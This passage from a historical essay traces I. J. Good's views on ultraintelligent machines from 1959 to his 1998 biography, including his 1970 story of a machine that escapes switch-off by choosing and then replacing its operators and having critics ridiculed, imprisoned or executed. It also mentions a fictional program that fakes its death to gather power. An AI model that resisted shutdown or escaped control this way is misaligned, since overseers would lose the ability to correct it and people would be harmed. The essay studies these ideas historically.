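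In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Luke Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog (2012), reprinted the article's main passages on the dangers. Good argued that even a small chance of the machine arriving soon deserved attention, because the effects "would be so enormous, good or bad". He hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed "the implications and the safeguards" by 1980, and said someone should start an association to consider them.

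Good's own figures can make this argument strong. In 1965 he had valued the machine at £10¹⁷, but was unsure whether that value was positive or negative, so the difference between a good result and a bad one was £2 × 10¹⁷. If the machine had a 1 per cent chance of arriving soon, and the association would improve the odds of a good result by one in a million, the association would be worth £2,000 million on average. This result depends heavily on the £10¹⁷ figure, which Good had extrapolated from an estimate of Keynes's value, but even a thousandth of the result, £2 million, would have paid for an association. Nobody had started one by 1980. The Singularity Institute, which took up much the same task, began in 2000.

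### Switching the machine off

Some people, Good wrote, thought they could stop the machine from taking over by being ready to switch off its power. Turing had suggested something similar in 1951, and Bowman manages it in the film. Good replied with a short story about how the machine might prevent it:

1. The machine recommends who should operate it.
2. It recommends paying them well, and selects older men who won't worry about losing their jobs.
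3. It replaces these men with robots, so that nobody can switch it off.
4. It has its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks".
5. If necessary, it later has them imprisoned or executed.

The machine begins with recommendations that a sensible manager might accept, such as hiring well-paid older men, and needs no force until the last step, when it is already in charge. In 1965 Good had relied on the machine's advice to keep it under control, but here the machine uses its advice to escape control. He did not comment on the difference. A committee that asked such a machine how to control it might well get advice that helped it escape.

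Good did not explain why the machine would object to being switched off. HAL objects because it thinks disconnection is death. A more general reason is that almost any goal is easier to achieve if the machine keeps running and acquires resources. lukeprog finds this idea in Thomas J. Ryan's 1977 novel *The Adolescence of P1*, about a computer program that fakes its own death to gather power in secret.

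Good concluded that people should watch the machines' "motivation", "just as we should with politicians". This returns to his view in the IBM lecture that the important thing was to give machines the right aim. But the machine in his story has dealt with its critics, so people would lack the kind of help that courts, journalists and rival candidates give them in watching politicians.

Good did not mention HAL in these passages, though readers in 1970 might have thought of it. Unlike HAL, which kills the people who could disconnect it, Good's machine chooses those people and makes sure they are well paid.

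### A world with nobody in it

Good also considered a future in which machines had taken over and humans, no longer needed, had died out. The machines would still have a "complex and interesting" social life, but he thought it would seem pointless with nobody left to care about it. If machines cannot be conscious, there would be "only a zombie world".

Good thought a world without consciousness might be preferable to many past human societies, in which most people lived in misery and a few in luxury. He judged the total utility of such societies to be negative, and that of a world without consciousness to be zero. In an invented example, 90 people have lives worth −1 each and ten have lives worth +5 each. The total is −40, so an empty world would be better. If the 90 lives were worth +1 each, the total would be 140 and extinction would be a great loss.

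Good was therefore not arguing that extinction would be acceptable whatever the alternative. The comparison also works only if the machines feel nothing, and his 1965 paper had left open whether a machine could feel pain. If machines do have feelings, a world of them could be worse or better than any human society, depending on whether they suffer or are happy.

lukeprog lists this passage as an early account of "pointless" optimisation, in which a machine pursues a worthless goal very efficiently. That isn't quite what Good meant. He expected the machines' activities to be interesting, and thought them pointless only because nobody would be there to take an interest.

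### Asking the machine about ethics

In 1982 Good considered how to design an ethical machine. He wrote that after 2,500 years the philosophical problems were "nowhere near solution", and he asked whether people had to solve them first. He thought they could not rule out building an ultraintelligent machine and then asking it to solve them.

This has the same weakness as Good's docility proviso, and ethical advice may be harder to check than technical advice. Engineers can build a control device and see whether it works, but there is no agreed test for whether an ethical answer is correct. If the machine concluded that it ought to replace people, they would have trouble telling whether it had made a moral discovery or was serving its own interests.

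Philosophers could still look for mistakes in the machine's reasoning. But the machine would have to behave tolerably while it worked on the problem, so its designers would need to give it some provisional ethics.

In 1982 Good was willing to consider building the machine before anyone knew how to make it ethical, though he worded this cautiously and did not say he favoured the approach. He did not mention HAL in this passage either, although a computer ordered to deceive its crew would have been a convenient example.

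### The 1998 biography

Barrat visited Blacksburg after Good's death to ask his friends how he had arrived at the idea of an intelligence explosion. One friend, Leslie Pendleton, had become Good's assistant in about 1980 and had looked after his papers for decades. When Barrat asked whether Good had ever discussed the subject, she said that he had changed his mind about it, but that she would need to look through his papers before she could say more.

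The IEEE Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award in 1998 and asked him for a biography as part of his acceptance speech. He submitted one, playfully written in the third person, but nobody read it aloud at the ceremony. Pendleton remembered the occasion on Barrat's last day in town and gave him a copy of the biography with other papers he had requested. Barrat read it in his car before driving home.

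In the passage that Barrat prints, Good quotes the 1965 paper's opening sentence. He notes that he wrote it "during the Cold War" and says he now suspects that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". His reason is that "because of international competition, we cannot prevent the machines from taking over". Referring to himself in the third person, he adds, "He thinks we are lemmings."

With the new word, the sentence becomes "The extinction of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Taken literally, this means people could avoid extinction by not building the machine early, but Good presumably meant that the machine would probably cause extinction. He was playing with his own famous sentence, and he wrote "suspects", which is weaker than "expects".

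Julius Lukasiewicz had already altered Good's sentence in a similar spirit in 1974. In a passage quoted by lukeprog, he wrote that human survival "may" depend on building the machine early, or that the machine might take over and make the human race redundant.

Good ended the passage with another sentence from the 1965 paper, saying that people would probably construct "the deus ex machina" in their own image. In the paper, this came just after he had declined to guess how ultraintelligent machines would design later ones, and he seems to have meant that the first machine would work somewhat like a brain. After the remark about lemmings, the same words suggest that the machine might inherit human faults.

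### Can the document be trusted?

Barrat thought probably only Pendleton knew the biography existed, but Good had submitted it to the Computer Society, so someone there presumably received it. Barrat also thought its account of Bletchley had probably never been seen before. He prints only a short passage, with a gap in the first sentence, and does not say whether another copy is among Good's papers at Virginia Tech. A copy there or in the Society's files would let historians read the whole text and check the date.

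The IEEE Computer Society's page about Good contains nothing like the passage, but this is only weak evidence against it. The page's list of his honours stops in 1990 and leaves out the Society's own award, so most of the page was evidently written before 1998.

Pendleton's recollection gives the document some support, since she told Barrat about Good's change of mind before she found the text. But she may have known of it only from seeing the biography in 1998, in which case her memory and the document would be a single piece of evidence.

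Barrat makes several mistakes elsewhere in the extract. He gives Good's birth year as 1915 instead of 1916, places him in Hut 18 at Bletchley instead of Hut 8, and dates his work on the perceptron to 1960, more than a year too late. Barrat also had a reason to welcome the document, since his book warns about the intelligence explosion. He was struck to find that he and Good "had something important in common".

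Still, the passage is very probably genuine. It is easier to get a date wrong than to miscopy a page in one's hand. The passage repeats two sentences from the 1965 paper, and both match Good's original wording except for a hyphen. Barrat also named Pendleton, a professor and administrator at Virginia Tech, who could have contradicted him.

Good had a chance to correct his sentence publicly in March 2005, when Virginia Tech issued three pages from the paper as Technical Report 05-3. The abstract still begins with "The survival of man", and the university's catalogue entry describes the report as a reprint from the 1965 volume and mentions no later comment. Good was 88, and a colleague may have arranged the reprint. Authors also usually leave the wording of a reprint alone, so the unchanged wording is only slight evidence that he did not feel strongly about the correction.

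### How much Good changed his mind

Barrat calls the passage a "U-turn". He had always grouped Good with optimists such as futurist Ray Kurzweil, and the opening sentence of the 1965 paper supports that reading. But Good's other writings were less optimistic than that sentence.

| Year | What might happen to people | How to control the machines | Cooperation between countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Utopia or extermination | Give them the aim of serving people | Not discussed |
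| 1962 | Great benefits, with overpopulation and unemployment | The United Nations controls a single oracle | American and Russian machines could unite |
| 1965 | Survival, or perhaps redundancy | The machine explains how, if it is docile | Not discussed |
| 1970 | Possibly extinction | Watch the machines' motivation, since switching them off may fail | Computers could help to bring peace |
| 1998 | Extinction, he suspects | People cannot prevent a takeover | Competition defeats it |

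Pendleton told Barrat that Good had changed his mind "about the intelligence explosion". He had changed his mind about what would happen to people afterwards. Nothing in the 1998 passage suggests that he had begun to doubt the explosion itself, since machines that could take over the world would presumably have to be very capable.

Even that change may have been fairly small. Suppose that in 1965 Good thought the chance of extinction was 30 per cent. Evidence worth 5 decibans would multiply the odds by about three and raise the chance to about 58 per cent, which could have been enough for him to replace "survival" with "extinction".

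Barrat compares the passage with another revision late in Good's life. According to Good's friend, the statistician Golde Holtzman, Good raised his probability that God exists from zero to 0.1. Under Bayes's theorem, no evidence can raise a probability of zero, so Good must have decided that his starting probability was wrong. He had considered extinction possible since at least 1959, so he didn't have to make the same correction there.

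Good's view of control had changed more, but much of the change came before 1998. By 1970 he already thought that a clever machine could evade its operators' control, though he still believed that careful people might prevent this, and he wanted an association to work out how. By 1998 he seems to have given up that hope.

The clearest difference is in what Good expected of countries. In 1962 he hoped that American and Russian machines would unite, and in 1970 he mentioned a proposal for "press-button peace", based on computerised international cooperation. In 1998 he blamed international competition for making a machine takeover unavoidable.

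He did not explain how competition would have this effect, but other people had. lukeprog quotes a 1966 argument by a writer named Cade. A country that builds a superhuman machine will want its advice on national policy. The advice will be worse if the country limits what the machine may know, but without limits the country will in effect hand control to the machine. Any country that refuses to do this risks domination by one that doesn't refuse, so sooner or later someone will build the machine and obey it.

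Whether an agreement could prevent this depends on what the countries want. In a hypothetical race between two countries, each might prefer that neither builds the machine but fear being the only one without it. Inspections could then be enough, because each would hold back if it knew the other was doing the same. If each country most wanted to be the only one with the machine, the agreement would also need penalties severe enough to make cheating unattractive. Good seems to have expected neither kind of agreement to work.

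His comparison with lemmings suggests a different problem from a race between countries. In popular belief, lemmings follow one another over a cliff without noticing it, while countries in a race may see the danger and keep going because none can safely stop alone. Warnings, which Good had tried in 1970, might help people who haven't noticed the danger but would do much less for those who already understand it.

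The Cold War may have been Good's reason for wanting the machine, which could explain why he worried more about international competition after the Cold War ended. He did not say in 1965 what danger the machine was needed to avert, but Barrat suggests that he was thinking of problems such as the nuclear arms race, war and pollution. If the danger was mainly nuclear war, people had less need of an early machine by 1998. Its risks could then have seemed to outweigh its benefits even if Good thought it no more dangerous than before.

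Good could have kept the word "survival" for another reason. In a passage that lukeprog quotes, the roboticist Hans Moravec argued in 1988 that people should develop intelligent machines even though the machines threaten our existence, because a deadly virus or an asteroid will come sooner or later and a larger, more competent culture has a better chance of surviving it. The end of the Cold War does not affect this argument. If Good considered it, he apparently did not find it convincing enough to keep the word.

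No evidence links the film to Good's change of mind. The film was thirty years old by then, and he attributed the change to competition between countries, whereas HAL turns on its crew because of conflicting orders. Barrat, who was writing a book about dangerous machines, would probably have mentioned HAL if Good had brought it up in the biography.
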